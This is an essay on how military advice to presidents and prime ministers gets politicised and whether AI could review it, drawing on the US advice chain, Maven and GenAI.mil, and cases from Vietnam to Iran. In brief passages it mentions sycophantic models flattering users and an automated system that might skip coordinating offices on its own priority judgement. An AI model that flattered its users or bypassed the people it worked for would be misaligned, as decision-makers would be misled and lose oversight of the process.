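# Using AI to Review Military Advice to Political Leaders

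## How does military advice reach a political leader, and what AI do the staffs already use?

Military advice is the professional judgement that senior officers give to the political leaders who decide on war and defence policy. It covers what the armed forces could do in a crisis, what each option would risk, and often which option the officers prefer. A president or prime minister rarely sees the working papers behind it. People in half a dozen offices may have written, cut, merged and softened a recommendation before it arrives, and some of them will have put other aims ahead of accuracy. Scholars call advice politicised when professionals shape it to serve partisan aims, please the leader, or steer policy towards an institution's preference.

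Military staffs now use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, draft papers and compare options. The same kind of software might also check a recommendation that other people have written, before or when it reaches the decision-maker. This use, which can be called AI review, is a branch of AI decision support, meaning software that analyses information, or drafts, ranks or criticises options, for a person who makes the decision. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe how armed forces used rule-based aids for decades, for instance to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, before developers began to add systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data. They also warn that such systems can reduce the human role in a decision as well as strengthen it, despite the word "support".

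Users can rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it more than its accuracy warrants (algorithm aversion).

### Who decides and who advises

Civilian control is the principle that elected or appointed civilians, not officers, decide on war and defence policy. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington set out its best-known theory in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, civilians set the aims and leave military matters to officers' professional judgement, and in exchange officers stay out of politics. He called the alternative subjective control, in which a party, class or institution keeps officers in line by making them share its outlook.

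Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy, disputed this division of labour in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion in wartime and found that all four questioned their generals closely, on operational detail as well as on aims. He calls this relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which civilians and officers debate frankly but the civilians have the final say. By Huntington's account, a leader who audits the military content of a recommendation is straying into the officers' sphere, but by Cohen's, such auditing is part of the leader's job.

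The gravest decision of this kind is whether to begin using armed force at all, known as the resort to force. American officials describe the roles of leader and adviser in conventional terms. In a speech published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the Pentagon's policy chief said that elected leaders ultimately decide whether and how to use force, and that the department owes them its best advice.

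### One recommendation on its way to the president

Suppose a hostile government starts seizing merchant ships in a strait, and the president asks what the armed forces could do about it. The first answers usually come from the combatant command for the region, a headquarters under a four-star officer. Its planners prepare several military options, known as courses of action. They might propose to escort the ships, bomb the raiders' bases, or occupy an island that dominates the strait. Under American joint doctrine, each option should be adequate to the aim, feasible with the forces at hand, acceptable in cost and risk, distinguishable from the others, and complete. All five tests leave room for judgement, especially "acceptable". The commander chooses which options go to Washington and which one to recommend. Suppose this commander favours the escort and warns that bombing could start a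 wider war.

At the Pentagon, an action officer on the Joint Staff takes on the work. The Joint Staff consists of the officers and civilians who serve the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. Action officers do the bureaucracy's daily work of writing papers, making charts, giving briefings and getting other offices to agree. Samuel Canter, a Pentagon planner who has also done this job at the White House and in the intelligence community, divides it into five stages in *Automating the Action Officer* (2026): a requirement appears, someone assigns it, the officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a deliverable (a paper, a course of action or a decision brief), and someone follows it through.

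In the case of the strait, the action officer condenses a long plan into a few pages and sends them to the intelligence, operations, logistics and planning staffs and to the lawyers. Each office may agree, or object and ask for changes. Much of the shaping of the advice happens at this point, even if nobody intends it. The officer may drop a sentence about how long the navy could keep up the escorts to win the logisticians' agreement, or shorten "could start a wider war" to "moderate escalation risk" to save space. Supervisors up to the Director of the Joint Staff can then edit the text, return it or hold it back.

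The Chairman comes next. Section 151 of Title 10, in the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024), makes the Chairman the principal military adviser to the president, the Secretary of Defense, the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The other seven members of the Joint Chiefs, who include the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, are also military advisers. The Chairman must consult them and the combatant commanders "as necessary", and must inform the president of the range of military opinion "as he considers appropriate". So the Chairman has wide discretion over how much disagreement to report. But if another member of the Joint Chiefs submits a dissenting or additional opinion, the Chairman must present it at the same time as his own advice. Members may also advise the president on their own initiative, and need only inform the Secretary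 and the Chairman first.

In 2016 Congress tightened the Chairman's duty to consult, which until then had applied only "as he considers appropriate". The same amendment removed a clause that had required the other chiefs to give advice when the president or the Secretary asked.

The protection for dissent covers only the other seven members of the Joint Chiefs. A combatant commander, a Joint Staff planner or an intelligence analyst who disagrees has no equivalent right to have the objection put before the president. The chiefs also cannot object to cuts that lower-level staff make during drafting unless they know about them. In the example, if nobody tells the Chief of Naval Operations that a sentence about the navy's endurance has been removed, there will be no dissent to pass on. The right to dissent also does not protect members from dismissal. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's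 *Title 10, §151*, a president who removes a member early must notify Congress within five days and explain why, but this requirement does not prevent the removal.

General Dan Caine, Chairman since April 2025, said in a December 2025 talk that his task was to present the range of options, with their secondary and tertiary considerations, so that a president "can make whatever decision he wants to make" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *How the U.S. Military's Top Officer is Looking at the World's Hotspots*). This is a narrower idea of advice than recommending a course of action, and it makes the selection of options and the staff's wording of the risks more important.

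The recommendation also goes to the Secretary of Defense, a civilian appointed by the president. The Secretary's policy staff comment on the military options and may write a competing paper. The Secretary can endorse the escort, prefer the bombing, or ask for something else. As section 151 is worded, the Chairman can give the president different advice without the Secretary's consent, because it lists the president separately among the people the Chairman advises. But Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 153* places the Chairman's planning work under the "authority, direction, and control" of both the president and the Secretary, and a Chairman who openly contradicts the Secretary still has to work with them afterwards.

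The last stage is the National Security Council, where the president meets the vice-president and senior cabinet members, and the Chairman attends as military adviser. Committees normally discuss the issue beforehand, first at working level, then among deputies, then among the cabinet members themselves. The State Department may add a diplomatic option, and the intelligence agencies may add their own estimate of how the adversary would respond. The national security adviser, who works for the president, manages the agenda and often writes the covering memorandum, which may be the only part the president reads closely. Presidents can change this process as they please, and in a fast crisis may decide with a handful of people. The president can choose the escort option, combine it with something else, or reject every option. The order then goes from the president through the Secretary to the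 combatant commander. The Chairman may pass it on but commands no forces.

Political leaders also exert pressure down the same chain. Before the 2026 war with Iran, President Trump pushed Caine for weeks for a wide range of plans, from strikes on missile and nuclear sites to killing Iran's top leadership, according to a news report carried by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. The report describes Caine as rarely revealing a personal opinion on policy and giving advice confidentially. A staff that knows what the leader has asked for will draft with that in mind, for good reasons as well as bad ones.

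Britain follows the same principle through different institutions. The Chief of the Defence Staff is the government's principal military adviser and leads the Ministry of Defence jointly with the Permanent Secretary, a career civil servant responsible for policy advice and finances. Their advice goes to the Secretary of State for Defence and the prime minister, usually through Britain's National Security Council, which is a cabinet committee. The arrangement rests more on convention than on statute, and Britain has no equivalent of section 151. Since a reorganisation in 2025, the Chief of the Defence Staff has also commanded the heads of the navy, army and air force, who by custom can take a serious concern to the prime minister. Ministers can commit forces without a vote in Parliament, though they have often sought one since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. David Cameron dropped a plan to strike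 Syria in 2013 after the House of Commons refused to support it, but Theresa May ordered strikes there in 2018 without asking Parliament first. Unlike an American president, a prime minister also needs the support of cabinet colleagues, who share responsibility for the decision and so have their own reasons to want the advice tested.

### Language models in staff work

In this chain, AI use is most visible at the action officer's step. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. In August 2026 it added xAI's Grok and, after months of security testing, OpenAI's ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration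 began. By September, he said, 1.7 million of its 3 million people had used the portal, and about half a million seemed to use it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher weekly figure from another senior official. A weekly count should not exceed a cumulative one, so the two officials were probably counting different things.

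The known uses are mostly clerical, but some come close to informing politicians. According to Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's examples ranged from drafting correspondence to analysing drone footage. Army officers at Fort Leavenworth use language models to help write doctrine, the manuals that teach other officers to plan. One of them, quoted by DefenseScoop from an Army press release, advised treating the software like "a resourceful and motivated young officer" who may not have all the facts. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, June 2026) describes officials using the GenAI.mil portal to produce reports for the legislature. Such reports are a form of advice to elected leaders, but they are routine and far from a recommendation on war.

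Canter is less impressed, and writes that action officers in the same building still do essentially what their predecessors did in 1956. The two accounts could both be true if most of the half million daily users use AI to write emails and summaries, while ambiguous strategic assignments are handled much as before. Canter asks which parts of those assignments a machine should take over, and uses a real failure as an example. It involved an order to merge operational and intelligence reporting into a new decision tool by a fixed date. The department's deputy had signed the order days before leaving office and named nobody to contact. It reached Canter weeks late, after several offices had received it by mistake. The order depended on technical infrastructure that did not exist, burdened senior executives with new reporting duties, and had no standing body to oversee it.

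Canter would readily automate the routing of such tasks, because a tool with access to organisation charts and regulations will send work to the right office faster and more accurately than a person. Canter sees the greatest danger in analysis, and argues that officers should frame the problem themselves before they turn to a model, or the staff will be unable to explain its own conclusions. Subordinates already tend to agree with the boss, and sycophantic models, which flatter their users, would make this worse. Canter does recommend using a model as a devil's advocate to attack the plan, which is close to a small-scale version of AI review. Canter concludes that automation would have improved the routing of the failed order and perhaps the analysis, but the project would still have failed, and too much automation might have made a bad idea look legitimate.

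Canter also suggests that an automated system given the organisation's priorities might skip some offices if it calculated that delay would do more harm than incomplete coordination. Canter concedes that this is politically dangerous and could make thinking more uniform, and would leave such prioritising to older software with explicit, traceable rules. The worry seems well founded, because coordination, though slow, also lets dissent reach the top, such as when logisticians say that the navy cannot keep up the escorts.

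Advice on the use of force is nearly always secret, which has so far limited what staffs can draft with the portal. Canter expects unclassified work to keep outpacing classified work, because classified networks have no outside connection and differ in design. Mazol said in September that the department would extend the leading models to its secret and top-secret networks and to its most restricted programmes. President Trump had already ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster in a June memorandum, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises.

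### Maven, from targeting to planning

Language models have run on classified networks for some time as part of the Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to bring AI to combat forces, which had far more drone video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public description. The platform combines many data sources in one map. In 2024, Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had 179 of these sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. A user can pick one, compare the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. The software also proposes and ranks strike options. In exercises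 in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

The language models in Maven do work closer to that of a staff. They help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action, according to a former Maven technology chief whom CSIS cites from Katrina Manson's book on the project. Palantir's documentation lists a tool for analysing uploaded documents and another for building assistants that hold an organisation's own information. Anthropic's Claude has been the model behind these functions, though a dispute with the Pentagon has put its future in Maven in doubt. A planner could presumably upload a draft options paper and ask for criticism, but no public account describes anyone doing so.

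Maven has spread quickly. Every combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Mazol's figures in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The war in Iran was the main reason for the increase. A March 2026 memorandum ordered that Maven become a permanent budget programme. NATO has its own version, which runs on models from the French company Mistral and from Meta, among others. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) announced that the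 system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and was cleared for the alliance's classified network. In one exercise that year, staff used it to automate the script and the moves of the opposing force.

In Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS put this at ten times what had been possible before the system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that the question was no longer whether such warfare worked but how to extend it to more than three million users. These figures come from officials with a programme to promote, and they measure volume but don't show how many of the targets were the right ones. The advocacy group ARI, which wants Congress to guarantee a minimum of human involvement in lethal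 decisions, points to documented targeting errors in the same operations and doubts that analysts had the capacity to check the software's recommendations.

This record has little direct bearing on advice to a president. Targeting software deals with questions that have fairly definite answers, such as whether an object is a missile launcher and which aircraft can reach it first, and developers can train it on large numbers of labelled images. A recommendation on whether to use force depends on how an adversary would react, what the political aim is worth and what allies will tolerate, and there is no comparable stock of past cases with known answers. Planning lies between the two. Nadibaidze and colleagues list course-of-action analysis, early warning and simulation among the uses at the strategic level. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate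 and rank courses of action, and language models that their makers advertise for writing briefings. It argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often fails to apply to another. The same caution should apply to successes, so thirteen thousand strikes are not evidence that a model can tell a sound recommendation from a slanted one.

### What the public knows about AI at the top

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the Chairman, Caine, who said at a conference in September 2025 that Joint Staff colleagues were already using AI to "see and sense" risks and to spot places where tensions might escalate. Caine also called for a "global risk algorithm" that would weigh many variables at once. DefenseScoop's *Joint Chiefs chairman wants ‘global risk algorithm’ to help measure threats worldwide* (2025) adds that some of the tools in use were artificial general intelligence, but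 that term has no agreed meaning, so the remark is hard to interpret. Caine was describing a warning system, which would help to decide which crises get attention before anyone writes a recommendation. In April 2026 Caine said that the armed forces were thinking hard about autonomous technology for command and control as well as for drones, according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). CSIS also name the Joint Staff, which prepares the Chairman's advice, among Maven's users, but what the Joint Staff uses it for is not public.

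AI can affect a leader's choice even if no one at the top uses it. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) argues that AI systems already filter the information commanders see and so shape which options look feasible. M.L.R. Smith's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) argues that earlier technologies changed the means available to a strategist, while AI also affects how people question assumptions and generate alternatives. Neither essay measures the effect, which may be small. If it exists, it begins at the combatant command, several steps before the Chairman, and people further up might not notice it.

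The public record contains little beyond this. It includes no case of a president, a Secretary of Defense or the National Security Council having an AI system check a recommendation on the use of force. It also doesn't show how much of an options paper a model may have drafted, or whether the people who receive such papers would be told. Secrecy explains much of this, and Wood and colleagues admit that they had to rely partly on educated guesswork about classified systems. The Pentagon has also become less forthcoming. In November 2026 its AI office, which runs Maven, took the name Super Intelligence Office on the president's orders, though its mission did not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reported that experts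 then urged the office to keep giving the public the kind of information it used to supply. Half a million people in the department use language models almost daily, so a model has probably written at least one sentence in a president's briefing papers, though this is an inference that nobody outside the government can confirm.

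## How does military advice become politicised?

Every office that edits a recommendation before it reaches a president has reasons to change it, most of them innocent. Politicisation starts when an adviser alters the professional judgement itself to serve some other purpose.

Partisan advice is meant to help a party or a candidate. An officer might vouch for a war so that the governing party can use the military's reputation to deflect criticism, or time a warning to hurt a president before an election. Trimmed advice protects the adviser's standing with the leader. The adviser softens a risk, drops an unwelcome option or keeps quiet, because everyone knows what the leader wants to hear. Steered advice pushes the leader towards a decision that the adviser or the institution prefers, classically by placing the favoured option between two bad ones. In the case of the strait, a commander who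 wanted escorts could, without stating anything false, offer the president a choice between a diplomatic protest, an escort mission and an invasion of the island.

Clear cases of officers giving partisan advice on war are hard to find in the American record. There is better evidence of politicians drawing officers into partisan politics. *Why "Best Military Advice" is Bad for the Military* (Golby and Karlin, 2018) lists accusations against three successive presidents: that George W. Bush made General David Petraeus the public face of the troop surge in Iraq, that Barack Obama misdescribed the advice of his Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on Syria, and that Donald Trump advertised the generals' support for his decisions. In a reader that the National Defense University compiles for senior officers, the historian Richard Kohn describes a general who refused to say which party he belonged to both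 times the White House personnel office telephoned to ask.

### Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

The best-known account of trimmed advice is H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), a history of the United States' entry into the ground war in Vietnam. McMaster, then an army officer and later Trump's national security adviser, writes that President Lyndon Johnson wanted to put off any large decision on the war so that he could win the 1964 election and pass his domestic programme. Johnson and his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, settled on gradually increasing pressure on North Vietnam, though the Joint Chiefs doubted that this would work. In March 1965 the Army's chief of staff returned from Saigon with an estimate that winning could take 500,000 troops and five years. By McMaster's account, the chiefs never pressed a joint assessment like this on the president, partly because each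 service was promoting its own solution. When Johnson announced an increase to 125,000 men in July, the chiefs did not tell Congress how many more they expected to need.

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979). They found that pessimistic estimates did reach Johnson, who understood the odds and chose to do the least that would avoid defeat. If they are right, franker advice would have changed little. Kohn and the political scientist Peter Feaver complain in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021) that many officers misread McMaster as saying that the chiefs should have stood up to the civilians and resigned. They think a habit of resigning in protest would make things worse, because presidents would start choosing senior officers for their pliability.

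In February 2003, a few weeks before the invasion of Iraq, a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many troops an occupation would need. Shinseki said it would take something like several hundred thousand. Two days later the deputy secretary of defense, Paul Wolfowitz, told another congressional committee that this was "wildly off the mark". Iraq then fell into disorder that the smaller force could not control, and in 2006 the general in charge of the region told the Senate that Shinseki had been right. The usual reading is that the public rebuke of an honest expert taught other officers to keep quiet.

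Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, later maintained that Shinseki had not raised the objection in private. Shinseki had also been fighting Rumsfeld over the Army's size and equipment, so a sceptic could see the high figure as the Army defending its budget. Shinseki retired on schedule that June, contrary to the popular story that Rumsfeld fired him. But he had been rebuked, and the lesson would have been the same whatever his motives were.

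General Stanley McChrystal's assessment of the war in Afghanistan is the usual example of steering. McChrystal, the commander there, reported in August 2009 that the mission could fail without more troops, and the report leaked to the Washington Post in September. His accompanying request gave options of roughly 10,000, 40,000 or 85,000 more troops, and he favoured the middle one. In October, while President Obama was still deliberating, McChrystal publicly dismissed a narrower strategy like the one Vice-President Joe Biden supported. Obama complained, "I have one option that was framed as three options", a remark Golby and Karlin take from Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars*. Woodward also reports that the Vice-Chairman of the Joint Chiefs drew up a plan for about 20,000 troops, and that the Chairman did not want it to go to the White House. Obama eventually sent 30,000 more troops.

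McChrystal's defenders point out that the president had already adopted an ambitious strategy in March and had then asked the new commander what it would take. The troop request may also have an innocent explanation. Janine Davidson, a former Pentagon official who reviewed war plans, found that civilians expect several rough options quickly, while the armed forces train officers to work out one plan in detail and recommend it. Davidson often received a single option to put before the Secretary. I find it hard to see how anyone could tell from the troop request alone whether it reflected habit or design.

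The wider dispute is over how common steering is. The political scientists Risa Brooks, James Golby and Heidi Urben argued in 2021 that generals limit or engineer civilians' options to run wars as they see fit. *The Process Is Working* (2021), a reply, calls the charge unsubstantiated.

### The advice before the 2026 war with Iran

News organisations have reported the advice given before the war with Iran in unusual detail, though almost entirely from anonymous officials, some of whom had reputations to protect. The fullest account is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, told Trump in the White House Situation Room that a joint campaign could destroy Iran's missiles within weeks and bring down its government. American intelligence officers checked the pitch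 overnight and judged that killing Iran's leader and crippling its forces were achievable, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were not. When Trump asked Caine, the Chairman, for his view, Caine replied that the Israelis habitually oversell.

Caine was much more guarded about the war itself. In the following days he told Trump that a major campaign would run down American weapons stocks, including missile interceptors, and that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz. The Washington Post's *Trump's top general foresees acute risks in an attack on Iran* adds that he warned of the lack of allied support. But he repeatedly said it was not his role to tell the president what to do. Caine offered no opinion at the final meeting on 26 February, the day before Trump gave the order.

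Some officials saw this as softening his advice. *Balancing act*, a CNN report by Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky from before the war, quotes one source as saying that Caine was "pulling punches" at the White House compared with what he said to other officers. The Joint Staff denied it. Caine reportedly wanted to avoid the kind of open clashes that had lost Mark Milley, an earlier Chairman, his influence with Trump. He had also watched the administration force out dozens of senior officers. But the report also says that he delivered written objections to a draft defence strategy and recommended ending the bombing campaign in Yemen, which the Secretary of Defense had championed. Caine's supporters say he was doing what a Chairman should do.

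Some critics accused the general of saying too little, while others suspected the military as a whole of trying to steer policy. Boot, in *Trump Should Take the U.S. Military's Warning on Iran Seriously*, read the press reports as a sign that the armed forces were making their worries public. After the war began, the Yorktown Institute's *The President's Military Options Are Dangerously Limited* blamed the war's failures on a military culture that tries to set policy.

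Some of the distortion happened after Caine had given his advice, and a perfectly honest paper would not have done much to prevent it. On 23 February Trump wrote that Caine thought a war with Iran would be "something easily won", which the Post's sources flatly contradicted. According to the New York Times, Caine might warn about one part of the operation and then mention that the country had plenty of cheap precision bombs, and Trump tended to hear the second remark as cancelling the first. In March Trump told a radio interviewer that his advisers do speak their minds, but that "I convince them all to, let's do it my way". *How the National Security Council typically functions* (Treverton, 2026), which quotes the interview, notes that the administration had halved the council's staff and made the Chairman an occasional rather than a regular member.

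Caine appears to have kept raising doubts during the war. Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026) describes a White House meeting in July. In August, ANI's *US General Caine warns Trump advisers airpower won't defeat Iran* (2026) relayed a CNN report that he thought airpower alone was unlikely to achieve the president's goals.

### Why advisers shade their advice

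Feaver offers the leading theory of these incentives in *Armed Servants* (2003). He borrows the principal-agent model from economics, treating civilians as principals who want something done and officers as agents who know more about the work and may want something different. Officers are "working" when they obey in substance as well as form, and "shirking" when they do not. Shirking in his sense includes inflating an estimate to get an option rejected, leaking, appealing to Congress behind the president's back, and dragging out the execution of an order. Officers weigh what they would gain by getting their own way against the punishment they expect, which depends on how likely civilians are to notice and how harshly they would respond.

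The theory directly explains steering, because a leader who cannot check an estimate will not catch an inflated one. It also suggests why trimming happens, since a leader who cannot tell honest dissent from steering may punish both. Kohn's list of the pressures on officers is consistent with the theory. It includes careerism, which rewards silence, and what he calls institutionalism, or putting one's service or command ahead of the country. James Dubik, a retired general, objects to treating soldiers as mere agents when leaders are using their lives. That is a fair ethical objection to the theory, but it matters less for predicting how officers behave.

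Feaver's account leaves open how much a leader can learn from an adviser known to want something different. Crawford and Sobel (1982) answered this in *Strategic Information Transmission* with a model that economists now call cheap talk, because the adviser can say anything without direct penalty and the leader cannot verify it.

In the standard example, the true need is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, 1 stands for 100,000 troops. Only the adviser knows the true need. The leader wants to send exactly what is needed, while the adviser wants to send that plus a fixed extra amount, b. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the number sent and their ideal number, and both know b.

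Suppose b is 0.05, or 5,000 troops. If the leader believed every figure, an adviser who knew that 40,000 were needed would ask for 45,000. If the leader then subtracted 5,000 from every request, the adviser would ask for 50,000, and so on. The adviser can therefore credibly report a broad range but not an exact figure. The leader chooses the midpoint of whichever range the adviser reports, and the adviser reports the true range if no other message would lead the leader to choose a number the adviser likes better.

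An adviser whose true figure lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be equally happy with either answer, or advisers near the boundary would switch messages. So the boundary plus b must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. Each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.2, as *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out. If the lowest range has length L, three ranges add up to 3L + 0.6. They must fill the whole line, which has length 1, so L is about 0.133 and the cut-offs fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges would add up to 4L + 1.2, which is more than 1, so the adviser can credibly use at most three.

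| Adviser's message | True need | Leader's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Small force | 0 to 13,300 troops | 6,700 |
| Medium force | 13,300 to 46,700 | 30,000 |
| Large force | 46,700 to 100,000 | 73,300 |

With two ranges, the lengths add up to 2L + 4b, so L is positive only if b is below 0.25. If the disagreement is that large or larger, the advice carries no information, however expert the adviser is.

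In the example, an adviser known to want more troops is most informative when asking for few, which is why a general's warning against a larger force tends to impress. Even a small bias can cause a much larger error. With b at 5,000 troops, the leader's typical error (the root mean square) is about 12,600. It would be 28,900 with no advice, but only 5,000 if the leader let the adviser decide. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) reaches the general conclusion that when the bias is small enough for advice to be informative, delegating the decision works better than taking advice. Democracies still keep decisions about war in civilian hands, on the principle that civilians have, in Feaver's phrase, a right to be wrong. In this example, following that principle adds roughly 7,600 troops to the typical error.

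Real advisers are probably more forthcoming than this. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than the theory predicts. Leaders also hear from several advisers and can check some of what they hear. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older family of models in which the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In the simplest of those models, the adviser discloses everything, because a leader who knows that the adviser has a figure will assume the worst if it is missing. The argument fails if the leader does not know that the figure exists. The best theoretical case for a reviewer is therefore that it could make false statements riskier and point out what is missing.

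### Can military advice be apolitical?

Almost everyone agrees that officers should not serve a party, but it is harder to agree on whether advice on war can be free of politics in the wider sense of choices about values. Fissell (2026), in *Boundaries*, argues that at the top of government it almost never can. Calculating the fuel for one convoy is a technical matter, but fuelling an army means taking fuel from something else, and experts have no special authority over which use matters more. Decisions that reach cabinet level are likely to involve such trade-offs.

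Fissell, a law professor, therefore draws the line between advising and advocacy. Officers may supply information on political questions and argue for a position on technical ones, but should not normally campaign for an answer to a political question. He relies on Feaver's 1996 formula, "The military quantifies the risk, the civilian judges it." Fissell defends the rule on the grounds that officers have spent their careers in a hierarchy whose values differ from those of a democracy, and that public admiration for them can drown out other voices. He allows exceptions because soldiers risk their lives and have a claim to be heard, and he would let officers advocate policies that strengthen liberal democracy. That last exception looks shaky, because deciding which policies strengthen democracy is the kind of contestable judgement that the rule withholds from officers.

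Golby and Karlin criticise the phrase "best military advice", which spread through the Pentagon in the 2010s although no statute uses it. Senator John McCain called giving such advice a duty, including on policy and strategy. Golby and Karlin object that "best" implies a single answer that outranks civilian views, and that a president who rejects it will suffer politically if it leaks. They also doubt that anyone can produce purely military advice, since the merit of an operation depends on its political purpose, which may change as the operation's costs become clear. They want officers to offer several real options with the costs, timelines and risks of each, and to say whether they are giving a formal assessment or a gut feeling. Their model is a 2013 letter in which the Chairman, General Martin Dempsey, laid out five ways of using force in Syria without pressing for any of them.

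Both proposals would have officers inform more and advocate less, and Caine's conduct in February 2026 tests them. He stayed close to Fissell's rule, and the president apparently came away believing that the war would be easy. One case based on anonymous sources cannot settle whether the proposals work, and a blunter Chairman might have lost access to the president. Still, the case suggests that a determined listener can easily discount a list of risks that comes without an overall conclusion.

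If advice at this level always contains value judgements, nobody can check it against a neutral standard of the right decision. A reviewer can still check narrower points. In the case of the strait, these include whether the navy has enough ships for the escorts, whether the planners considered a limited strike and left it out, and whether the paper applies the same standard to the risk of escalation from bombing as from escorting. Such checks would catch some steering, and some trimming if the reviewer could see earlier drafts. They would not reveal motive, because the soundness of Shinseki's estimate did not depend on whether he gave it out of candour or to protect the Army's budget. An AI reviewer that flattered its user would add more trimming.

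Even the search for omissions depends on the leader's aims, because a missing option matters only if it might serve one of them. At the final meeting on Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States should not attack if the goal was regime change, but could succeed if the goal was to destroy Iran's missile programme. A reviewer could test both parts of that statement against the intelligence, but it was up to the president to choose between the two goals or decide that neither was worth a war.

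## How well do existing ways of challenging advice work?

For decades, governments have tried to have people do this kind of checking by staging debates among advisers, appointing official sceptics, asking outsiders to write rival estimates and telling junior staff they have a duty to object. An AI reviewer would supplement these arrangements or replace some of them, and would face several of the same problems.

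### Groupthink and its critics

Many of these arrangements draw partly on the theory of groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis published in 1972. Janis studied why President Kennedy's able advisers approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, as well as Vietnam and other cases. He concluded that a close-knit group under stress, with little outside contact and a leader who reveals a preference early, starts to put agreement ahead of accuracy. Members keep their doubts to themselves, and everyone takes the silence for consent. Some act as "mindguards", who suppress dissent on the leader's behalf. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook account, adds that leaders sometimes pick people for this role. Janis advised leaders to hold back their own views at first, bring in outside experts and have someone play devil's advocate.

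The evidence for Janis's theory of groupthink is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, which makes it easy to find the symptoms in the failures and overlook them in the successes. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested the model on historical accounts of such decisions. They found that the symptoms were associated with bad procedures, but not with close-knit groups or outside threats. Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam in 1998 using newer records, and put more weight on the two presidents' worries about domestic politics.

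The remedy for bad advice depends on its cause. An awkward question may help a group that has sincerely talked itself into a bad plan. It is less likely to help when an officer has softened a warning to keep the president's favour, because the officer already knows the risk.

### Debates, appointed critics and rival teams

The political scientist Alexander George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed using the existing rivalries between departments. In his system, advisers argue for different options in front of the president before the president has settled on one. A neutral manager makes sure that every serious option has an advocate, and helps advocates who lack the staff, information or access to argue well. The manager also watches for malfunctions, such as a unanimous recommendation that nobody has examined. In the case of the strait, the manager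 would notice that nobody was arguing for a limited strike and find someone to do so. Advocates have some protection because they speak for whole departments.

The weak point of multiple advocacy is the person who manages the debate. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, a study of Jimmy Carter's presidency, Moens gives this job to the national security adviser. But Carter's adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had strong views of his own and fought the Secretary of State over them. A president who dislikes argument can also invite fewer people. Argument itself can do harm. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, treats destructive conflict among advisers as a danger alongside conformity. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, which pools 78 articles on senior managers, concludes that disagreement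 over strategy harms organisations on balance. This may be because firms in trouble argue more, but the result is still a reason not to assume that more dissent is always better.

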